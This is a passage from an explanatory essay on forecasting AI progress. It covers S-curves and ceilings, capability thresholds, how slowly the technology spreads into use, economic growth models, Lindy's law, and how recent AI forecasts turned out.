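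Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. On this formula, that is possible only if AI helps with at least nine tenths of what used to fill their time. Her figure is rough, and Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his own modelling. But if her figure is about right, either choosing what to work on took up little of the researchers' time, or AI now helps them do it.

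AI can fully automate a job only once it passes the threshold in every skill the job needs, so the date depends on the last skill to pass. Suppose coding and judgment both have a threshold of 100 and a ceiling of 1,000, but judgment doubles only every eight months. Coding passes its threshold after 27 months and judgment after 54, so people remain necessary for the 27 months in between. If the ceiling for judgment is 90, it never reaches the threshold and people always remain necessary.

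An uneven plateau protects against some effects much better than others. It could preserve many jobs, because a job usually requires many different abilities. It protects less against weapons, because a human team can supply whatever the model lacks. Anthropic's lower threshold requires only that the model help people significantly, which it can do despite serious gaps in its abilities. The threshold of doubling the pace of research doesn't require full automation either.

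### What a high plateau still changes

A plateau well above the thresholds gives people almost no extra time before the effects begin. Suppose that alarming incidents start at a capability of 50 and the large effect comes at 100. People have four months between the two on the exponential, 4.3 months under a ceiling of 1,000, and more than fourteen months under a ceiling of 110. Ord worries about large jumps from one model to the next because society would lose the chance to learn from the damage that moderately powerful models do.

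The extra time comes after capability nears the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability reaches 900 after four years and four months, and from then on it can rise by only another ninth. Regulators, employers and security services would no longer be preparing for systems that become obsolete within months. They could study a nearly fixed level of capability and improve their defences year after year.

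A plateau also lets rivals catch up. If one developer is six months behind another and both follow the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, the leader is about 2.7 times as capable when it nears the threshold of 100. The ratio falls to 1.4 after four years and to 1.05 after five. If growth continued without a ceiling and the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month lead would make the leader eight times as capable. Ord expects faster self-improvement to widen the gap this way and make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. The catch-up under a plateau assumes that both developers face the same ceiling, though two companies with different algorithms might level off at different heights. It also assumes that the leader doesn't use its temporary advantage to stop the other.

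A ceiling also limits the worst case. If a second, far more dangerous effect becomes possible at 10,000, the exponential gets there after 53 months. A ceiling of 1,000 rules that effect out, while delaying the first by less than three weeks. If the first effect is the replacement of human researchers and the second requires superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, a plateau between them would still transform the economy and make new weapons possible. But the people trying to keep control would face systems that make mistakes and can fail to foresee a countermeasure.

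Governments or companies could also impose a ceiling. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes speed limits on monthly capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability. A pause would prevent the large effect for as long as it held, provided it began below 100. Measurement error makes it hard to pause just below that level. If an evaluation could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a regulator who wanted to be sure of staying below 100 would have to order the pause at a measured level of 33, more than six months before the exponential reaches the threshold.

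## Translate capability into effects on the world

When AI passes a capability threshold, an effect becomes possible, but people still have to build products, buy them and reorganise their work. The effects therefore follow their own curve, which can lag far behind the capability curve. How much the lag matters depends on how long capability takes to rise.

On a logistic curve, the ratio A/(K − A) grows at a constant percentage rate. It is 1/9 when capability is at 10% of the ceiling and 9 when capability is at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. This takes

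ln 81 / k, or log₂ 81 ≈ 6.3 doubling times

With the four-month doubling time of the worked example, capability takes about 25 months to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The height of the ceiling doesn't affect this. With a ceiling of 1,000, capability passes 100 after 27 months and 900 after 52. A student who started a three-year degree when capability passed 100 would graduate after the plateau had begun. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, the rise would take only 44 months, less than one American presidential term.

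An S-curve doesn't guarantee that people will have more time to adapt, although the forum post that called exponential takeoff a myth concluded that they would. AI capability can go through a whole S-curve before a legislature drafts and passes a law about it and enforcement begins.

### How long earlier technologies took

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added most to British productivity growth only after 1850. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor around the flow of work, which often required a new building. Electric motors supplied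 less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than three quarters in 1929.

Companies could buy computers from the early 1950s, yet the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle credits the spread of the internet with about one percentage point of yearly US growth in the late 1990s.

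In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson predicts that AI, like other general-purpose technologies (GPTs), will take decades to have a big economic impact. He says he doesn't need to follow the technical details to see this.

Part of each historical delay, though, came from the technology itself, since early steam engines wasted fuel and early computers were weak and expensive. The delays therefore overstate how long people take to adopt something that already works well. AI also reaches users through devices they already own. But a company that wants to reorganise itself around AI faces much the same problem as the factory owners did, and a better model doesn't necessarily speed up the reorganisation.

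### Capability and diffusion in sequence

Economists call the spread of a technology into use diffusion, and it often follows an S-curve too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, combine one logistic curve for what AI can affect with another for how much people use it. To a first approximation,

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

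In this formula, m is the share of the economy's labour tasks that AI affects, d is the share of those tasks for which people use it, and a is the productivity gain when they do, expressed as a natural logarithm. The 0.6 is labour's share of income. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set m at 14% and d at 10%. In their middle scenario a is 0.35, which means 42% more output for the same cost. The result is a productivity gain of 0.3%, too small to stand out in national statistics.

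Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the gain. If AI could help with all cognitive work tomorrow, m would rise to 62%, but with use still at 10%, the gain would be only 1.3%.

Slow adoption can also hide changes in capability. Suppose that in the worked example 1% of potential users have adopted AI for some purpose when capability reaches the threshold of 100, and that adoption then takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. Half of potential users will have adopted it about 21 years after the threshold. Capability reaches 90% of a ceiling of 1,000 only 25 months after the threshold, when fewer than 2% have adopted it. Someone who watched only the economy would miss both the rise in capability and its end. If adoption took five years instead of 20 to go from 10% to 90%, half would have adopted it a little more than five years after the threshold.

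Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that developers can't build human-level AI in the lab alone. If models have to learn some skills from real use, slow diffusion would also slow capability gains.

### If capability stopped today

The same equation gives a rough estimate of what would happen if AI never improved again. Keep m at 14% and a at 0.35, and let use rise from 10% to 100%. Productivity ends up about 3% higher, ten times the present effect. GDP rises by more than productivity, because companies also invest in the machines that do the automated work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 and don't calculate a halt, but their curves and equations can be carried further:

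| Other settings taken from | Use reaches 90% of affected tasks | Eventual rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2045 | 6% |
| Substantial scenario | 2035 | 10% |
| Extreme scenario | 2032 | 14% |

(The GDP figures assume that displaced workers find other jobs.)

These figures are probably too low. The 14% is based on late-2025 data about tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude, with assistance weighted at half and rare uses at zero. If today's models could help with 30% of tasks, the productivity gain would be about 6%.

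Published forecasts based on existing abilities are lower still. The best known, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, puts the gain over ten years at no more than 0.66%, and below 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). In Erdil's reconstruction of the calculation, language models can help with about 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those is cost-effective, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Labour is half the cost of these tasks, so a 30% saving on labour makes them 15% cheaper, or about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

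Most of the gap between this estimate and the halt calculation comes from the 23%, which Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision. Without that factor, his numbers give 3.5%. The factor measures how much was worth automating at the prices of the time, so it is poorly suited to a twenty-year forecast in which the same abilities get cheaper. Erdil objects instead that the estimate describes "LLMs, but better" and leaves out everything that future AI might newly learn to do. That omission makes it a weak forecast of AI but a reasonable starting point for estimating the effects of a halt.

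*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) also relies on AI's early effects. It projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075, so about 40% of the 2075 gain arrives in the first ten years.

Narayanan expects much more from today's models. He thinks the economic potential is already there, and that companies and governments would remove the obstacles over a couple of decades "even without model improvements". The obstacles he lists include unreliable models, old computer systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. He gives no percentage, but he compares AI to the industrial revolution, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 3%. Task-by-task estimates do miss some of the gains from reorganising work. For example, an economist in 1890 who estimated the benefits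 of electricity by adding up the savings on lamp oil and steam would have left out the assembly line.

Many effects would therefore still come after a halt, including cheaper software, routine paperwork and customer service, and the resulting job losses. Researchers could also keep running existing models on unsolved problems. But a halt would rule out effects that need abilities no model yet has, such as the large effect in the worked example.

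### What decides between modest and explosive growth

Economists disagree about whether rising AI capability will lead to faster economic growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet spread. Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies many models of AI feedback, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his explanation that production depends on its weakest links. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were.

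The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, extra output of one task is worth less and less unless the others keep up. Suppose that AI makes a share s of all tasks free and unlimited while the inputs to the other tasks stay the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

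| Elasticity (σ) | 2% of tasks become free | 50% become free | 90% become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% more output | 19% more | 78% more |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 2 times as much | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 20% more | 512 times | A billion times |
| 1 or above | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would add little to output at the lower elasticities. Jones also calculated that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs. The formula gives the same number when σ is 0.2.

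The formula behind that figure leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, those tasks would have twice the inputs and output would double again, to about 2.4 times its original level. This would take years, because accountants would have to become nurses and electricians, but it shows how much the result depends on what replaced workers do next.

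An elasticity below 1 also explains why transformative technologies end up looking small in the national accounts. Coyle notes that the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to less than half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP. People spend a smaller share of their income on goods that have become cheap and a larger share on those that are still scarce, and she expects AI's share of spending to shrink in the same way.

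Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, though they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
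| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios include weak links, so weak links alone don't keep growth modest over a few years. Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario because AI does 30% of all labour tasks by 2030, up from 1.4% in mid-2026, and because investment rises along with it. Jones, whom a sceptic might cite for slow growth, also co-authored this scenario.

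For growth to stay that fast, the bottlenecks themselves have to give way. If machines could do every task, output would no longer depend on the number of workers, and the economy could grow at the rate

i/v − δ

where i is the share of output that people invest, v is the value of the capital stock in years of output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues put v at 3.5 and δ at 5%, so investing a quarter of output gives growth of about 2%. If machines became so productive that capital worth a single year's output was enough, the same investment would give 20%, and a shortage of workers would not slow it down.

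The main disagreement is over whether machines will be able to do every essential task. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually automates all bottleneck tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption for physical work, since many movements that are easy for people are hard for machines. If a single essential physical task can't be automated at any price, people remain necessary even with unlimited computing power.

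Research could in principle get around the bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the models of Jones and his co-authors, where slowly improving tasks hold back growth, with a 2026 model by Davidson, Korinek and others, where growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The scenarios above leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they can't show this. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, a figure Korinek and colleagues call a likely lower bound.

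Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also by Erdil, predicts no substantial acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, arguing that the strongest feedback comes from reinvesting output in chips, machines and power plants. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled is evidence against this prediction for algorithms, but the prediction is still plausible for GDP, which includes a lot of physical work.

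### Whether diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. They argue that inventing methods, developing products and getting those products into use each have their own speed limit. They therefore expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

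In his 2026 talk, Narayanan added evidence on reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it does reliably, but can't trust the second to do anything important unsupervised. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Even a gain that small matters a great deal if reliability was already close to 100%.

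He also divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. AI mainly speeds up writing the code, which he puts at about a third of the work. If the rest took as long as before, even instant coding would make a team only 1.5 times as fast. This seems to describe many software companies fairly, though not Anthropic if Cotra's estimate is right.

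One reply is that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. *Economic Research 经济研究*, a copy of a report from Anthropic's Economic Index, finds that use of Claude has become more even across American states and could equalise within two to five years. This is good evidence that access is spreading quickly, but weaker evidence of economic change, because people in every state could use AI equally often but only superficially. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

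The stronger reply is that some effects don't depend on wide adoption. Average productivity changes only when millions of people work differently, but one group with a capable model is enough to develop a dangerous pathogen, and one company can automate its own research without persuading anyone else to. Slow diffusion could even make such harms worse, if hospitals and public agencies take years to adopt AI defences while attackers adopt AI at once. A forecaster should therefore ask how many people have to change what they do before each effect happens. If it is only a few hundred, the effect will follow the capability curve closely.

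### Use, revenue, jobs and science in 2026

Usage figures suggest that AI's diffusion is still near the bottom of its S-curve. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to survey data that Korinek and colleagues cite. Most firms use it for few tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that people did only 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, though most forecasters had expected even less, at 4%.

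AI revenue has grown faster than superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected. They thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July of that year. Few products have grown so quickly at that size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will spread slowly at first, as electricity did. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, and some of it comes from companies that are only experimenting with AI.

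The effects on jobs and GDP are small so far. Todd, who expects rapid progress, finds no large effect on either, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, September 2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the extreme scenario equally well. The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so small effects in 2026 are very weak evidence about which one is under way.

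Mathematics has changed much faster. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. No industry had to reorganise first, because a company could run its own model and mathematicians or a computer could check the proof.

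AI's effects come more slowly in other sciences than in mathematics, but faster than in the wider economy. A drug that AI proposes within days, for example, still has to go through trials and win approval. The gains could still be large, and GDP would record only part of them. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth.

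## Weigh the models in one forecast

A forecaster can give each model a weight, the probability that it describes AI progress well enough for the question at hand, and calculate one forecast from all of them. A forecaster who uses only one curve ignores what the others imply.

### The procedure

1. State the question as a threshold and a date, using a measure that suits the effect.
2. List the possible shapes of growth so that they don't overlap. If the threshold is 100, a faster-than-exponential rise that stops at 30 counts as a low ceiling.
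3. Give each shape a prior weight, based on earlier trends and on the range of plausible ceilings.
4. Multiply each weight by the probability of the new evidence if that shape were true, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
5. For each shape, calculate the chance that capability passes the threshold by the date, and add up these chances in proportion to the weights.
6. Report the dates for several probabilities, along with the chance that the effect never comes.

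If w is a model's prior weight, L the probability of the evidence under that model and F(t) its chance of passing the threshold by time t, steps 4 and 5 are

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

P(t) = the sum of (new weight of model i) × Fᵢ(t)

The evidence in step 4 includes how well each curve fits the data and what is known about the causes of growth. For AI, the fit hardly changes the weights, because four different trends matched METR's results about equally well in the LessWrong reanalysis. Most of the change in the weights therefore has to come from what is known about the causes.

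### A forecast for the worked example

This section weighs four models of the worked example, in which the large effect comes when capability reaches 100. The prior weights and evidence probabilities below are illustrative judgments.

| Model | Prior weight | Probability of the evidence, relative to the exponential | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 35% | 1 | 35% |
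| Ceiling of 30 | 30% | 2/3 | 20% |
| Faster than exponential (r = 1.2) | 10% | 2 | 20% |

The model with a low ceiling gets less weight because OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling quickly again in 2026, which would be somewhat surprising if better data and algorithms were about to stop helping. The faster model gets more weight because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A factor of 2 is modest, and a late gain from reinforcement learning could also explain much of the doubling.

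The doubling time is uncertain too. Suppose its median is four months, with an 80% chance that it lies between two and eight (a lognormal distribution). The chances of passing 100 are then:

| Model | Weight | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 25% | 7% | 71% | Over 99% |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 35% | 7% | 70% | Over 99% |
| Ceiling of 30 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
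| Faster than exponential | 20% | 25% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Combined | 100% | 9% | 60% | 80% |

Over one year, the faster-than-exponential model accounts for more than half of the 9%, though it has a fifth of the weight. Moving all of that weight to the exponential model would cut the one-year figure to 5.5% and leave the ten-year figure unchanged.

Over ten years, the combined figure depends almost entirely on the weight given to the low ceiling, because capability passes 100 in nearly every other case. Each percentage point added to that weight lowers the combined figure by about a point. The table gives a zero chance of reaching 100 under the low ceiling, which is too strict because researchers might find a way around it. If they had an even chance of doing so and reaching 100 within the ten years, the combined figure would rise from 80% to 90%.

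Moving ten percentage points of weight from the exponential to the low ceiling lowers the three-year forecast by seven points. But the doubling time matters more than any such change. If its median is eight months instead of four, the three-year forecast drops from 60% to 24%. People who argue about the shape of the curve over this period may actually be disagreeing about how fast AI is improving at real work.

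The split of weight between the exponential and the ceiling of 1,000 hardly affects any of these figures, but it would matter a great deal for an effect that needs a capability above 1,000.

Forecasters should average the probabilities from the models, never the curves. With a four-month doubling time, capability after two years is between 21 and 64 under three of the models and about 7,400 under the faster one. The weighted average is about 1,500, which none of the models predicts.

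### Reporting the spread

In this forecast, the effect has a 10% chance of coming within about a year, a 50% chance within 29 months and a 75% chance within just under five years. Reporting only the median of 29 months would leave out this range and the 20% chance that the effect never comes.

Ord makes the same point about real forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time of when AI would be as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside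 that range.

Ord's median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In an August interview with Wiblin, he kept the median but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He suggests that mixing the distributions of experts who disagree is a reasonable approach, because each expert has a real chance of being right. Mixing works best when the experts rely on different evidence. If ten forecasters all extend METR's chart, their agreement deserves little more weight than one of their forecasts alone.

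### Lindy's law as a default

Setting prior weights is hard for someone who has no idea what drives a trend. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends Lindy's law for such cases: expect a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next y years is

y / (a + y)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven is 50%.

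*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the law has two incompatible versions. One sets the median remaining life equal to the age, which gives the formula above. The other sets the mean equal to the age, and the chance of ending within y years is 1 − (a/(a + y))². Alexander describes the law as what happens "on average", but his 22% comes from the median version, in which the average remaining life is infinite. The mean version gives 40%.

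Ord also explains why the law can be reasonable. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so its expected remaining life grows even though the chance hasn't changed.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend is supposed to have started:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
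|---|---|---|
| 1965, when Moore first described the growth in transistor numbers | 61 years | 3% |
| 2017, an earlier date that Alexander also mentions | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, when METR's faster trend starts | 3 years | 40% |
| 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up | 1 year | 67% |

Each of these dates belongs to a different trend, so the right one depends on which trend the forecast uses. A forecast that relies on a doubling time of about four months should use the age of that pace, about three years. In the worked example, the chance that the pace changes before capability reaches 100 is then 42%, compared with 24% for a seven-year-old trend.

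A trend can also end by speeding up. Alexander applies the law to the time until a trend "changes shape", and the last clear change in METR's trend shortened its doubling time from seven months to about four. The 22% therefore overestimates the chance that progress slows down within two years, and overestimates the chance that it reaches a ceiling even more.

Lindy's law is most useful for very young trends. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that pace it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. The law gives such a trend only even odds of lasting another five and a half months. The trend didn't last, as annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and should have passed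 $200 billion by September at that rate, but it reached only around $65 billion.

### What more knowledge does to the default

Lindy's law assumes near-total ignorance about how long something will last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) attacks the version of the formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed as a general rule. Caves imagines meeting a woman on her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Nobody would accept those odds, because everyone knows roughly how long people live. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that 20 have passed. The formula gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, even though the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

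Gott's predictions nevertheless did well when he applied his rule to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But these intervals put the remaining lifetime anywhere from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for a seven-year-old trend is between two months and 273 years. Ord points out that an estimate can be too high as often as it is too low and still be very inaccurate.

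A record of comparable trends would be AI's equivalent of a table of human lifespans. The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of starting date. The record of other technologies favours continuation when progress is counted in years, but much less clearly when it is counted in doublings. Counting in doublings also changes the Lindy estimate. METR's trend has gone through about 15 doublings since 2019, which gives a 31% chance that it ends during the next 6.6 doublings.

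Knowing about a trend's inputs changes the estimate of when it is most likely to end. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has about a 13% chance of ending in the coming year, and the yearly risk falls as the trend gets older. The supply of chips suggests that the risk will instead rise. Wiblin explains that AI companies have expanded quickly partly by taking chip production away from phones, games and other computers. By around 2030 they will be using a huge share of all the chips and memory made, so this source of growth will run out. The stock of chip-printing machines grows by only about 20% a year.

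Suppose a forecaster therefore puts the yearly risk that the trend ends at 5% for three years and 30% after that. The chance that it ends within two years is 10%, less than half of Alexander's figure, and the chance that it ends within seven is 79%, compared with 50% under Lindy's law. Someone who knows about the chip supply can thus be more confident than Alexander that the trend will last until 2028, but less confident that it will last until 2033. A slower supply of chips wouldn't necessarily stop capability growth, however, since algorithms could keep improving.

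### Who has to prove what

Alexander also uses Lindy's law to put the burden of proof on people who predict a plateau. If they have no model of AI progress, he asks why they reject Lindy's law as the default. This is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI will level off soon. But the law also gives even odds that the trend will end within seven years, so it doesn't support someone who is sure that progress will continue.

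The weights show more precisely how much evidence each side of the argument needs. If people give a low ceiling a 20% chance, raising their estimate to 80% takes evidence 16 times as likely under a low ceiling as under the alternatives. Lowering it to 2% takes evidence about 12 times as likely under the alternatives as under a low ceiling. The burden of proof depends on how far someone wants to move the estimate, and a large change in either direction requires strong evidence.

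Causal arguments are also biased, because people can list the obstacles they see but not the methods researchers will invent to get around them. People who analyze bottlenecks carefully therefore tend to predict the end of a trend too early. That is a reason to keep some weight on plain extrapolation even after hearing a persuasive case for a limit. The case for a limit still deserves weight too, since someone who extrapolated Spain's long economic boom in 2008 would have been badly wrong for the next ten years.

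### How recent forecasts turned out

Looking back over 18 months, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He judges that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

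Todd's formal predictions come from LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people in an earlier survey, with a more mixed result. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close.

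| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% (survey) | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), end of 2025 | 88% (survey) | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% (survey) | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion (survey) | $30 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey) | 0.6% |
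| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. AI then stayed on the fast trend. Such a midpoint, like an average of curves, may be a value that neither trend predicts. He could have given each trend a probability and reported both results. His second reason is that he underrated how quickly low scores can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

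Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025 and underestimated revenue. In January she published forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including a median time horizon of 24 hours. She also expected annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year.

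By March, Cotra thought the time-horizon forecast was much too low, but it has held up better than her revised guess. Other forecasters had told her that a 10% chance of automated research seemed high. In March that figure felt about right to her again because, as she wrote on Planned Obsolescence, she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out.

The dates for automated AI research have swung even more. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered its estimate of the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because progress that year had been fast but without large jumps. It forecast a time horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. At METR's latest pace, AI would reach that horizon in early 2027. Wiblin began 2026 by explaining why experts had become more doubtful, but by July he had brought his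 own forecast forward by about a year. Four months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected automation in 2027.

The recent speed-up had a chance of under 4% under the model that Lifland and colleagues use. Someone who weighs several models should treat this as evidence against that model. If the chance had been 20% under a rival model and the two had started with equal weights, the first would now have a weight of about 17% and the rival about 83%. In practice the shift should be somewhat smaller, because the estimate of the speed-up is uncertain.

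Most of these misses have one cause, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem that the next forecast will also be too low. Progress sped up, and forecasts of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue all fell short together, so a dozen misses amount to only a few independent ones. The forecasters have also changed their methods. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, so adding a further correction to his numbers may count the same error twice.

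The record shows that forecasters' intervals were too narrow, and that returning to an older, slower trend repeatedly made their forecasts less accurate in these two years. It provides almost no evidence about the ceiling, because all these forecasts concerned the next year or two, which is too soon for a high ceiling to show.

### When one error costs more than another

A forecaster who worries about a disaster may be tempted to put extra weight on the fastest model, just to be safe. It is better to leave the probabilities alone and count the costs separately. If preparing costs C, being unprepared costs L, and preparation prevents a share e of that loss, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the effect is above

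C / (eL)

Suppose the loss would be 20 times the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent all of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so the 9% chance within a year justifies preparing now. If preparation would prevent only half the loss, the probability must be above 10%, and 9% is not enough. People who agree on every weight can therefore still disagree about whether to prepare now.

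Ord recommends that governments and universities put more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He compares an official who ignores that possibility to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual. Waiting for certainty doesn't work, since the uncertainty will probably last until the effects arrive.

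Preparing only for an early arrival can also mean passing up worthwhile long projects. Founding a research field, training students or writing an influential book takes about five years or more. In the worked example, a five-year project has a 24% chance of finishing before the effect, and a one-year project has a 91% chance. The longer project therefore has to achieve almost four times as much to be equally worthwhile, and some long projects do. Ord's timeline gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so on that timeline the longer project needs a much smaller advantage.

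If a public warning names a single year and that year passes quietly, people may also dismiss the whole concern. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027 because of the scenario named after that year. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also lists a mistake that cautious people make, choosing the plan they would regret least instead of the one that would do the most good.

### Observations that should shift the weights

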